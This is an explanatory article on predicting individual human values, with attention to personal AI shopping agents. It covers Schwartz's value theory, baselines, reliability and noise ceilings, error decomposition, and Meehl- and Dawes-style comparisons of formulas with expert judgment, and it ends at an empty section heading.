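# How Predictable a Person's Values Are, and What Limits AI Models of Them

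## What it means to predict a person's values

A personal AI agent is a program that carries out everyday tasks for one user. If it can spend the user's money, it has to predict what the user would approve. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta's rival agent, Muse, infers a user's taste from years of their social media activity and handles a purchase up to the final approval, according to Sataua (2026) in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*.

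To predict a person's values is to estimate, from limited information, what that person considers important or right across many situations. People were doing this long before AI products existed. Psychologists have used questionnaires and statistical formulas, and families have to do it in hospitals when a patient can no longer speak. How well a human or a machine can predict someone's values depends partly on the method and partly on the person, since people change their minds and sometimes answer the same question differently a week later.

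### Four targets of prediction

Researchers who say they predict values may be predicting a survey answer, a choice, a lasting value, or the view a person would hold after reflection. A good score on one is only weak evidence of a good score on the others. Take a woman planning a summer trip who cares, or says she cares, about the environment.

A person's survey answer is the option she picks when an interviewer asks, for example, whether protecting the environment matters more than economic growth. Much of the evidence consists of such answers because they are easy to collect and to check predictions against. But they also depend on the wording of the question and her mood that day.

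Her choice is what she does, such as booking a flight that same week although a train was available. Price, time, habit and the options on the screen all influenced the booking, along with her values. Approving a shopping agent's purchase is the same kind of choice. Users of OpenAI's Dots agents still approve every purchase (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*), but OpenAI expects them in time "to delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, category or period (quoted in Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). An agent that has learned to predict approvals might make these purchases tolerably well, but it might have learned mostly when its user is in a hurry, rather than what the user values. A separate problem, which theorists call identifiability, is whether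 even an unlimited number of choices could single out one account of a person's values.

A lasting value is whatever keeps showing up across a person's votes, diet, job and holidays over many years. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they have to infer it from answers and choices. Companies tend to promise that their products will learn values of this kind. OpenAI writes in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that Dots "learn what matters to you", which is a larger claim than that they learn what a user will click on.

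Another target is the view she would hold after reflection, given the relevant facts, time to think, and the best arguments on each side. This may be the view she would most want an agent to respect in a serious matter, since few people would want a machine to hold them to an opinion they would drop after a little thought. It is also the hardest to score, because no record of it exists. Researchers can approximate it by giving people information and time and then asking again. But the result could depend on which argument a person heard first, in which case she may have no single reflective view to predict.

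Studies mix these targets more often than their titles suggest. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, turned the World Values Survey, a questionnaire used in more than 70 countries, into statements for language models to predict. Many of the statements express values, but "I feel very secure these days" describes a person's circumstances, and someone who values security above everything might well disagree with it. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 people which values they saw expressed in social media posts. Their model predicted each person's reading better than other people's readings did, but how someone reads a post about humility doesn't show how much humility matters to them.

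### Schwartz's theory of basic values

Much of the research on lasting values uses a theory of ten values by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance, and guide people's lives. Attitudes and norms, by contrast, concern particular actions, objects or situations. For example, wanting a stable society is a value, while disliking a certain politician is an attitude.

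| Value | What the person seeks | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
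| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Avoiding acts that upset others or break expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

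On this account, the order in which a person ranks values distinguishes them from other people. Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, where neighbours such as power and achievement have similar motives and values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) points out that people pursue opposing values, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings. A single observation can therefore mislead anyone trying to predict a person's values. The woman who flew may have put comfort first on that occasion and the environment first on most others.

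The circle also helps predict how an attitude relates to each value. If an attitude correlates most positively with one value and most negatively with another, its correlations with the other eight should rise and fall in order around the circle. Schwartz tested this with more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2002–3, who said how much they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Respondents who ranked conformity and tradition highly tended to disagree, and those who ranked universalism and hedonism highly tended to agree. A pattern can be clear across a group this large and still leave much doubt about any one person in it.

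Schwartz reports support for this structure in samples from 67 nations. When researchers in 18 countries added items they thought his list had missed, the analysis revealed no further basic value. He acknowledges that nobody can test definitively whether the list is complete. A later version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

*An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* describes the questionnaire for the 19-value version, which consists of 57 short statements about an imaginary person of the respondent's gender. One reads, "It is important to her to care for nature." The respondent marks how similar she is to that person, from 1 (not at all like me) to 6 (very much like me), and researchers average the ratings for the items that belong to each value.

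Raw averages can mislead because some people give high marks to everything. Researchers often convert them into relative scores, for instance by subtracting each person's overall average. Suppose one respondent gives nature a 5 and averages 4.8 across all the statements, while another gives it a 4 and averages 3. The first has the higher raw score, but her relative score for nature is 0.2, while the other's is 1. A model could predict raw scores fairly well by learning who tends to give high marks, without learning much about anyone's priorities.

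### How researchers score a prediction

The simplest score is accuracy, the percentage of questions on which the predicted answer matches the real one. Accuracy means little without a baseline, a deliberately simple rule to compare the model against. If 60% of people give the same answer to a question, predicting that answer for everybody scores 60% without any information about the individual. A model that scores 65% on the question has gained five points by using information about the person, and this gain over the baseline is the model's skill. On a question where 95% of people agree, the same rule scores 95%, so a model that scores 93% does worse than the baseline.

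In the World Values Survey test, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 200 statements that a person had endorsed and had it pick that person's answers to other questions. With the answers grouped into broad positions, it got 63.5% right. Random guessing would have scored 45.4%, and GPT-4o scored 54.8% without any information about the person, so the 200 statements clearly helped. But always giving the most common answer worldwide scored 65.0%. GPT-4o therefore beat random guessing by about 18 points and its own score without the statements by about 9, but did slightly worse than the most common answer. Readers need to know the baseline to judge how much skill a score of 63.5% shows.

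Percentage correct treats a near miss like a wild one. For answers on a scale, researchers mostly use three other measures. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and captures whether the people with higher predicted scores really are the people with higher scores. Mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and answer, in the units of the scale. R-squared compares the predictor's squared errors with those of a rule that guesses the group average for everyone:

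R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average)

A value of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect. Suppose four people rate the nature item 2, 4, 4 and 6, for an average of 4, and four predictors each try to predict those ratings.

| Guesses | Correlation | Mean absolute error | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
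| 4, 4, 4, 4 (the average each time) | Undefined | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 3, 5 (right order, one point too low) | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3, 4, 4, 5 (right order, too close together) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4, 6, 2, 4 (varied, but unrelated to the answers) | 0 | 2.0 | −1 |

The top two rows have the same mean absolute error, although one predictor knows nothing about the individuals and the other has them in perfect order. The middle two rows have the same perfect correlation, although neither predictor gets everyone right. And the bottom row shows that R-squared can fall below zero: a predictor that makes bold, personal, wrong guesses does worse than one that gives everybody the average. (Some researchers use "R-squared" for the correlation multiplied by itself, which can never be negative and would award the second row a full 1. It pays to check which one a study means.)

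### Retest agreement and reliability

All these scores treat the person's recorded answer as correct, but that answer also has errors, which researchers estimate in two main ways.

Retest agreement is the share of questions a person answers the same way when asked again later. If a woman repeats 80 of her 100 answers two weeks later, a model that matches 75 of the 100 looks better than it would if she had repeated them all. Like accuracy, retest agreement needs a baseline. A person with no opinion who picked "yes" at random 60% of the time would still give the same answer twice to 52% of yes-or-no questions (0.6 × 0.6 for two yeses, plus 0.4 × 0.4 for two noes).

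Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects lasting differences between people rather than noise. At a reliability of 0.7, lasting differences account for 70% of the variation in scores, and noise accounts for the other 30%. A measure can have high retest agreement and still have low reliability. If almost everyone rates kindness a 6 on both occasions, retest agreement is very high, but people hardly differ and the few 5s may be mistakes, so reliability could be close to zero.

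Many studies estimate reliability from a single sitting using Cronbach's alpha, which rises when answers to the items meant to measure one value are more strongly correlated. *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* reports alphas from 0.43 for tradition to 0.77 for stimulation on a 21-item form of Schwartz's questionnaire, which has only two items for most values. On a 57-item form, alphas ranged from 0.57 to 0.87. More items help because random errors in the answers partly cancel out. But alpha doesn't measure change between weeks, and a bad mood that lowers every answer that day will look like a lasting trait. A high alpha is therefore weak evidence that someone would answer the same way next month.

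### Three sources of failure

Suppose an AI agent books a hotel and its user is annoyed. She may be inconsistent, and would have approved the same booking on Monday but happened to refuse it on Thursday. The agent may have lacked information, for example if she had turned against the hotel chain after a conversation that left no trace in anything it could read. Or the agent may have overlooked an objection that was plain in her emails. A better model fixes only the last of these problems. Statisticians call the error from the other two irreducible, because even the best possible rule using the same facts about her would still make it. New facts can reduce the part that comes from missing information.

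A score alone does not separate the three, but a comparison sometimes can. Jiang and colleagues also tried a plain statistical rule on the same task, which finds the other respondents whose answers most resemble this person's and predicts their majority answer. It scored 73.7%, ten points above GPT-4o. The rule used a large set of other people's answers but no additional information about the person, so at least those ten points of GPT-4o's error came from the model. The remaining 26 points are harder to assign because each respondent took the survey only once, so we can't tell how many of those answers the person would have repeated.

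## Irreducible error and the ceiling on accuracy

When researchers score predictions by squared error, a standard formula separates irreducible error from learning error, the part that a better model would remove. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, used it to ask why algorithms predict the course of people's lives so poorly, and it applies equally well to values:

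E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²]

Y is what the researchers want to predict, such as a person's rating of a statement about caring for nature. X is all the information the model has about that person, and f(X) is the model's prediction. m(X) is the average of Y among everyone with the same X. E means the average over the whole population and, strictly, also over the samples the model might have learned from. The left side is the expected squared error. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, and the second is the learning error.

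A model has to give the same prediction to everyone with the same X. The prediction with the smallest squared error across that group is the group's average, m(X).

Suppose the population is six people, who rate the nature statement from 1 to 6, and the model's only input is whether each person recycles.

| Person | Recycles | Rating (Y) | Group average (m) | Prediction (f) | Squared error | Irreducible part (Y − m)² | Learning part (m − f)² |
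|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | Yes | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chloe | Yes | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | No | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Eve | No | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finn | No | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Dividing by six gives an average squared error of 1.17, of which 0.67 is irreducible and 0.50 is learning error. The two parts don't add up to the squared error in individual rows. For instance, the model gets Ana exactly right because it overestimates recyclers by the same amount that she is above their average. The parts do add up within each group, because differences from a group's average sum to zero.

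Predicting the overall average of 4 for everybody would produce a total squared error of 10, so this model has an R-squared of 0.3. The best possible rule predicts 5 for recyclers and 3 for everyone else, and has an R-squared of 0.6. No algorithm can get above 0.6 if its only input is whether a person recycles.

### How new information shrinks irreducible error

Suppose the researchers also ask who spends most weekends outdoors, and Ana, Ben and Dev say they do. The best rule can then separate Ana and Ben, who average 5.5, from Chloe, and Dev from Eve and Finn, who average 2.5. The irreducible total falls from 4 to 1, and the highest possible R-squared rises from 0.6 to 0.9, although the six people haven't changed. Error is irreducible only given certain information, so a large irreducible error may only mean that nobody asked the right question.

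Extra questions can also make predictions worse. With four groups instead of two, a model has fewer people from whom to learn each average, so its learning error may go up. Lundberg and colleagues point out that the choice of outcome and information affects both kinds of error, while the algorithm and number of training cases affect only learning error.

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families to find out where predictions had gone wrong. They describe three sources of irreducible error, all of which have counterparts for values. Something may happen after researchers collect their data, as when a bereavement makes a man care more about tradition. A survey may also leave out a fact that mattered, or record one too coarsely. A yes-or-no question about religion, for example, puts a monk in the same group as someone who goes to church only at Christmas.

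*The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues, 2026) proves that no processing of a given set of data can raise the ceiling on accuracy, and that adding data can never lower it. The paper then considers predicting which of 10,219 adults in a health survey had long-term blood sugar above a diagnostic threshold. The estimated ceiling on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among people above the threshold and the accuracy among the rest, was 71.1% with questionnaire answers alone, 71.5% with physical and laboratory measurements alone, and 76.2% with both. The ceiling was higher with both because each source contained information the other lacked.

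The best model scored 75.4% with both sources, less than a point below the ceiling. This small gap does not prove that better algorithms couldn't improve accuracy.

The researchers estimate the ceiling from the probabilities their own models assign. If those probabilities are well calibrated, the estimate equals the model's own accuracy, so it leaves out any pattern that every model missed. The method can also overestimate the ceiling. When the researchers shuffled the outcomes at random, which makes the true ceiling 50%, it returned about 53% for the combined data.

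More information doesn't always raise accuracy. Suppose a shopping agent puts the chance that its user would approve a purchase at 70%, and a new fact raises it to 80%. The best prediction is approval both times. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the accuracy ceiling rises only if the new information sometimes changes the best prediction. The fact may still be useful, for example in deciding whether to ask the user first.

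### Why a predictor can beat a person's own retest

Even a model with every lasting fact about a person would make mistakes, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Still, a model can match more than 80% of people's answers when they repeat only 80% of them on a retest, so retest agreement is not the limit on accuracy.

Suppose a person picks option i with probability pᵢ, independently each time she answers. The chance that two of her answers agree is the sum of the squared probabilities, Σpᵢ². A predictor that knows the probabilities should always name her likeliest answer, and will be right with probability max pᵢ. Since no pᵢ is larger than the maximum, and the probabilities add up to 1,

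Σpᵢ² ≤ max pᵢ × Σpᵢ = max pᵢ

If a person chooses among three options with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, she gives the same answer twice 46% of the time, but guessing her most likely answer is right 60% of the time. Her second answer is in effect a random draw from those probabilities, which can't on average beat the best guess. The same reasoning holds for other ways of scoring an answer.

How far the accuracy ceiling lies above retest agreement depends on how the noise is spread across answers. Suppose people repeat their answers to yes-or-no questions 80% of the time on average. If every answer is equally noisy, and p is the chance that a person gives their more likely answer, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8, which gives p = (1 + √0.6) ÷ 2, or about 0.887. A perfect predictor would be right 88.7% of the time. If instead 60% of the answers are fixed and the other 40% are coin flips, agreement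 is still 80% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), but the best predictor is also right only 80% of the time, because on average it gets half of the coin flips wrong.

| | All answers equally noisy | 60% fixed, 40% coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in two sessions | 80% | 80% |
| Same answer in three sessions | 70% | 70% |
| Same answer in four sessions | 62% | 65% |
| Best possible accuracy | 88.7% | 80% |

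The ceilings for other mixtures fall between these two. With more than two options, the ceiling can be slightly higher, but never above the square root of the average agreement, here 89.4%. The two cases produce the same overall agreement through three sessions and differ only from the fourth, and few studies ask even three times. A single retest therefore gives a range for the ceiling.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, reached the same conclusion by simulation. They trained a model on yes-or-no labels from two artificial annotators, whose probability of answering yes depended on one variable. The model's F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, was 0.67 against the annotators' labels, while the annotators scored only 0.58 against each other. Both annotators followed the same probabilities, so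 they could equally represent one person on two occasions. In another simulation, the researchers withheld from the model a variable that the annotators used. When that variable mattered enough, the model agreed with the annotators less than they agreed with each other.

*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) argues that a classifier which outperforms a reasonable model of a human may be "learning noise present in the dataset". This is a real danger when many teams tune their systems on the same small test set. The danger is much smaller when the test answers are new, since a model can't learn random noise in answers it has never seen. A score above retest agreement is a reason to check whether the test data was reused, but it isn't in itself a sign of error.

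Some researchers avoid the problem by calculating the ceiling directly from the best guess. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of how people categorize images, predicts each participant's choice from the majority choice for the same image. This ceiling suits models that give one answer per image, but it would be wrong for a model of individual values, which should predict when someone disagrees with the majority.

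### The ceiling for correlations

Correlations have a similar limit. Suppose each recorded score is a person's stable score plus independent noise. Reliability, written ρ, then equals the correlation between two sessions. A perfect predictor would output the stable scores, which correlate with the recorded scores at √ρ. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) proves that no predictor does better. A reliability of 0.64 therefore allows a correlation of up to 0.8.

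It is easy to forget to take the square root of reliability, because reliability is itself a correlation. In *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, van Bree and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers that estimate reliability by splitting the data in half and correlating the halves. Most of these papers treated the result as the maximum correlation a model can reach, when it is the maximum share of variance a model can explain. This mistake makes models seem closer to their ceiling than they are. With a reliability of 0.64, a model that correlates at 0.6 seems to have reached 94% of its ceiling (0.6 ÷ 0.64). It has actually reached 75% of the highest possible correlation (0.6 ÷ √0.64), and explains 56% of the variance it could explain (0.36 ÷ 0.64).

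Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of reliability is called correction for unreliability, or for attenuation. The method goes back to a 1904 paper by the psychologist Charles Spearman, and *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* sets out his model. The corrected figure estimates how well predictions track people's stable scores, but the correction doesn't make the predictions any better at matching what people say on a given day. If researchers underestimate reliability, the corrected figure will be too high, sometimes above 1.

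A language model's predictions can also be noisy, since it may give different answers when researchers run it twice. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) accounts for this with a lower joint ceiling, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If people's scores have a reliability of 0.64 and the model's have 0.81, the joint ceiling is 0.72, compared with 0.8 when only people's reliability is counted. This drop comes from the model's inconsistency rather than from people being harder to predict, and researchers can reduce it by averaging several runs.

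Researchers can also raise the ceiling by measuring people better. If they average k equally good measurements with independent noise, reliability rises from ρ to kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) (the Spearman–Brown formula). Averaging two measurements that each have a reliability of 0.64 gives a reliability of 0.78, which raises the maximum correlation from 0.80 to 0.88. This is one reason to predict a lasting value from many items rather than a single answer.

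For squared error, retest data give the limit directly. Both answers contain noise, so the average squared difference between two sessions is twice the noise variance of one answer. A perfect predictor's average squared error would be half that difference. Recommender-system researchers call this limit the magic barrier. For one set of ratings, *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) estimates the barrier at a root-mean-square error of 0.67, while the best recommender had an error of 0.86, leaving clear room for improvement.

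### Normalized accuracy in person simulations

Researchers who simulate real people with language models often divide the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency and call the result normalized accuracy. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best-informed simulations matched 72.8% of people's survey answers. Participants gave the same answers 79.5% of the time when retested two weeks later, so the normalized accuracy was 0.92.

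Retest agreement is a sensible benchmark for a perfect imitation, which would vary its answers exactly as the person does. Such an imitation would match her first answers as often as she does herself and get a normalized score of 1. A predictor that always gives her most likely answer could score higher. The simulations in this study were closer to that kind of predictor. In a subset of 200 people, they gave the same answer in two runs 95% of the time, while the people repeated their own answers 80% of the time. If the assumptions behind the formula hold, the ceiling is between 79.5% and 89.2%, and the simulations reached between 82% and 92% of it. The remaining gap of 7 to 16 percentage points reflects both missing information and faults in the model.

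The method used to adjust a correlation for people's own inconsistency can change the conclusion. On five personality traits, the same simulations correlated with people's answers at 0.86, and people's retest correlation was 0.95. Park and colleagues list a normalized score of 1.00, which would suggest that the simulations matched people's answers as well as people's own retests did. Dividing one average by the other gives 0.91, and the researchers' own correction for unreliability, which divides by the square root of the retest correlation, gives 0.88. An average of individual ratios can differ a lot from a ratio of averages, because someone with a very low retest correlation can have a very large ratio. The corrected 0.88 is the easiest of the three to interpret. The researchers also note that accuracy has no such correction, and they use correlations where they want to adjust for noise.

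Even the consistency figures aren't always comparable. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a retest accuracy of 81.72% across 17 tasks, close to the 79.5% above. But that figure includes partial credit for near misses on numerical questions, so it isn't the share of answers that people repeated exactly.

### What breaks the assumptions

All these calculations assume that the noise in one session is independent of the noise in the other, but memory breaks that independence. The textbook chapter *Reliability* defines a person's true score as her average over repeated measurements, each of which she experiences as if it were the first. Real participants may remember their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent. Suppose someone gives her likeliest answer to yes-or-no questions 80% of the time. If she came to the questions fresh in both sessions, 68% of her answers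 would match. If she remembers and copies a third of her answers, agreement rises to 79%, and the equal-noise formula gives a ceiling of 88% instead of the true 80%. A longer gap between sessions reduces this problem but leaves more time for her views to change.

Real change can have the opposite effect. If her probabilities are pᵢ in the first session and qᵢ in the second, and the answers are independent, agreement is Σpᵢqᵢ. Change can pull this far below max pᵢ, the ceiling on her first answers, but can't push it above. The equal-noise formula, however, can overestimate that ceiling. If she gives her most likely answer 80% of the time in the first session and every time in the second, agreement is 80% and the formula gives 88.7%, but the true ceiling on her first answers is 80%. Park and colleagues chose a two-week gap because few attitudes should shift in that time. Neuroscientists face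 the same difficulty when they show someone the same images repeatedly and her internal state changes between trials. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that common methods can then count the change as noise and underestimate the ceiling. Whether change should count depends on the task. It limits an agent that has only her answers from March and has to act in June, but it doesn't limit how well a model could predict what she said in March.

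Comparing retests after short and long gaps helps to separate change from noise. Revelle and Condon recommend immediate as well as delayed retests, to distinguish lasting traits from passing states. Even when the questions were identical, people in one sample in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) gave the same answer to duplicate personality items only about 73% of the time.

Carelessness can raise or lower a person's agreement with herself between sessions. Someone who pays attention in the first session and clicks at random in the second will agree with herself on about half of the yes-or-no questions, even if her first answers were perfectly predictable. Someone who always ticks the first box will agree with herself every time, and a model could predict her answers perfectly by learning that habit, without learning anything about her values.

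Finally, the probabilities in these formulas depend on what the predictor knows. An answer that looks random to a researcher with two questionnaires may depend on whether the person slept badly or has just argued with her brother. An agent with access to her messages might predict some of those answers and so exceed the ceiling that researchers correctly calculated from the retest.

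## Simple formulas compared with expert judgment

Since the 1920s, psychologists have compared two ways of making predictions about a person from the same facts. In one, an expert weighs the facts in their head. In the other, called actuarial prediction, a fixed formula combines them, so the same facts always produce the same prediction. The outcomes predicted were mostly grades, diagnoses and parole violations rather than values, but the expert's task resembles that of an AI agent that has to use facts about its user to guess what she would want.

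### Meehl's review and the 136 studies

The earliest comparison known to Grove and Meehl (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996) dates from 1928. For each of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of previous offences, pointed to success. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions, but left many cases undecided. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail.

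By 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected about 20 such studies in a book. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them, after other researchers corrected a statistical error in one. In a study of first-year college grades, the formula used only an aptitude test and high school grades. The counsellors also had more tests, a long questionnaire and an interview with each student, but their predictions were only as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men. In another study, a 30-item scale correctly predicted the results of electroshock therapy for about 81% of 343 patients, compared with about 45% for psychiatrists. Hospital staff judged the results of the therapy, which probably favoured the psychiatrists.

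Meehl's book led to many more comparisons, and *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 of them. Each study tested at least one human judgment and one mechanical prediction of the same people's health or behaviour. The humans always had all the information the formula had, and in most studies they had more. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

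In the same research, Grove and Meehl count 64 studies that favoured the formula, 64 that were close to ties, and 8 that favoured the expert. They treated a difference as a tie if it was smaller than the gap between 50% and 60% correct, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Experience and training made little difference to how well experts did compared with the formula. The eight studies that favoured the expert had no obvious feature in common, and Grove and Meehl attribute those results to chance and to the experts' extra information.

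### A model of an expert

Fitting a formula normally requires a record of outcomes. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula fitted without such a record could improve on an expert. He used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell which of 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. Each psychologist rated every patient using 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long personality questionnaire.

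For each of the 29 psychologists, Goldberg calculated the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings. He did not use the true diagnoses to build these simple formulas, yet 25 of them were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. The margin was small, though. The average correlation with the true diagnosis was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists.

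An equation shows where the gain came from:

Expert's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Formula's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Rₑ, which was 0.46, is the correlation between the best possible linear formula and the true diagnosis. A linear formula multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Rₛ, which averaged 0.77, is the correlation between the expert's ratings and the linear formula that imitates them. G, which was 0.68, is the correlation between the imitating formula and the best one. C, which was 0.08, is the correlation between the part of the expert's ratings that the imitating formula misses and the part of the diagnosis that the best formula misses.

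Multiplying G by Rₑ gives 0.31 for the formula. For the expert, the first term is 0.24 and the second is 0.05, for a total of 0.29. Imitating the experts with a formula therefore gained about 0.07, because the formula weighed the scores the same way for every patient, and lost about 0.05, because it couldn't express some real patterns that the experts had noticed.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, because their individual errors partly cancelled out. The average had a correlation of 0.35, but it required all 29 to read every case.

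### Why crude weights lose so little

The psychologist Robyn Dawes at first thought that formulas that imitate an expert's judgments worked by extracting the expert's sound principles from his erratic behaviour. He tested this with 10,000 randomly weighted formulas for each of several prediction problems. Only the direction of each weight was fixed, so that, for example, a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. He concluded in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that he had been wrong. On average, the random formulas did about as well as the ones that imitated experts, and giving every variable the same weight did better than either.

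*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports these correlations with the true outcome. The judges in the two rows on grades were graduate students rather than experts.

| Prediction | Human judges | Formulas imitating them | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
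| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The last row is somewhat unfair to its human judges, the admissions committee. Dawes could compare the committee's ratings with later faculty ratings for only 23 students, all of whom the committee had rated highly enough to admit. Its ratings of these students therefore varied less than its ratings of all applicants, which tends to lower the correlation.

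A small calculation shows why the weights matter so little. Suppose two predictors and an outcome are standardized, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The predictors correlate at 0.5, and the best weights are 0.4 and 0.2. The first predictor then correlates with the outcome at 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the second at 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The best formula explains 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.28 of the variance, so its correlation with the outcome is √0.28, or about 0.529.

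With equal weights, the sum of the two predictors has a covariance of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 with the outcome and a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. Its correlation with the outcome is 0.9 ÷ √3, or 0.520. Equal weights explain one percentage point less of the variance than the best weights, which count one predictor twice as much as the other. Even swapping the best weights, so that the weaker predictor counts double, gives a correlation of 0.491. The two predictors overlap, so a person who scores high under one set of weights usually scores high under another.

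Getting a predictor's direction wrong lowers accuracy far more. Subtracting the second predictor from the first gives a correlation of only 0.1. Equal weights can also lose more accuracy when predictors are negatively correlated. If the two predictors correlated at −0.5 and the best weights stayed the same, the best formula would explain 12% of the variance and equal weights 9%, a loss of a quarter. This could easily happen with values, since Schwartz's theory treats some of them as opposed. A person might take a job both for its status and for the good it does, although people who care a lot about one tend to care less about the other.

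Equal weights sometimes predict better than fitted weights because estimating weights from data introduces error. The grades data covered 90 students and 10 variables, or nine students per variable, and Dawes recommends at least 15 or 20 per variable before trusting fitted weights. The psychiatric data had 78 patients per variable, and the fitted formula predicted much better than equal weights.

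Experts still have to decide which variables to include and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated the overall severity. A formula that combined the recorded features predicted how long patients survived, but the doctors' overall ratings did not.

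Dawes also used a formula to predict whether couples were happy, subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Among 42 couples, only two of the 30 happy ones argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy ones did.

### Consistent random weights against assessors

A more recent study, Yu and Kuncel's *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (2020), analysed records of 847 candidates whom psychologists had assessed for management positions. The psychologists rated each candidate on seven qualities, including judgment, leadership and motivation, and then gave an overall rating. The study compared how well these overall ratings and formulas combining the same seven scores predicted supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

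They ran two kinds of random formula 10,000 times each. One drew seven positive weights and applied them to every candidate. The other drew new weights for each candidate, to imitate an assessor with no consistent policy.

| Correlation with job performance | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
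| Same random weights for everyone (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Consistent random weights beat the psychologists in 77% of runs at Company A and in every run for both samples at Company B. At Company B, the psychologists did only slightly better than weights that changed at random from one candidate to the next. But each sample combined the work of 23 to 30 assessors, so some of the apparent inconsistency may be disagreement between them. The figures for the best weights are slightly too high, because Yu and Kuncel fitted and scored those weights on the same candidates.

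### Friends, computers and language models

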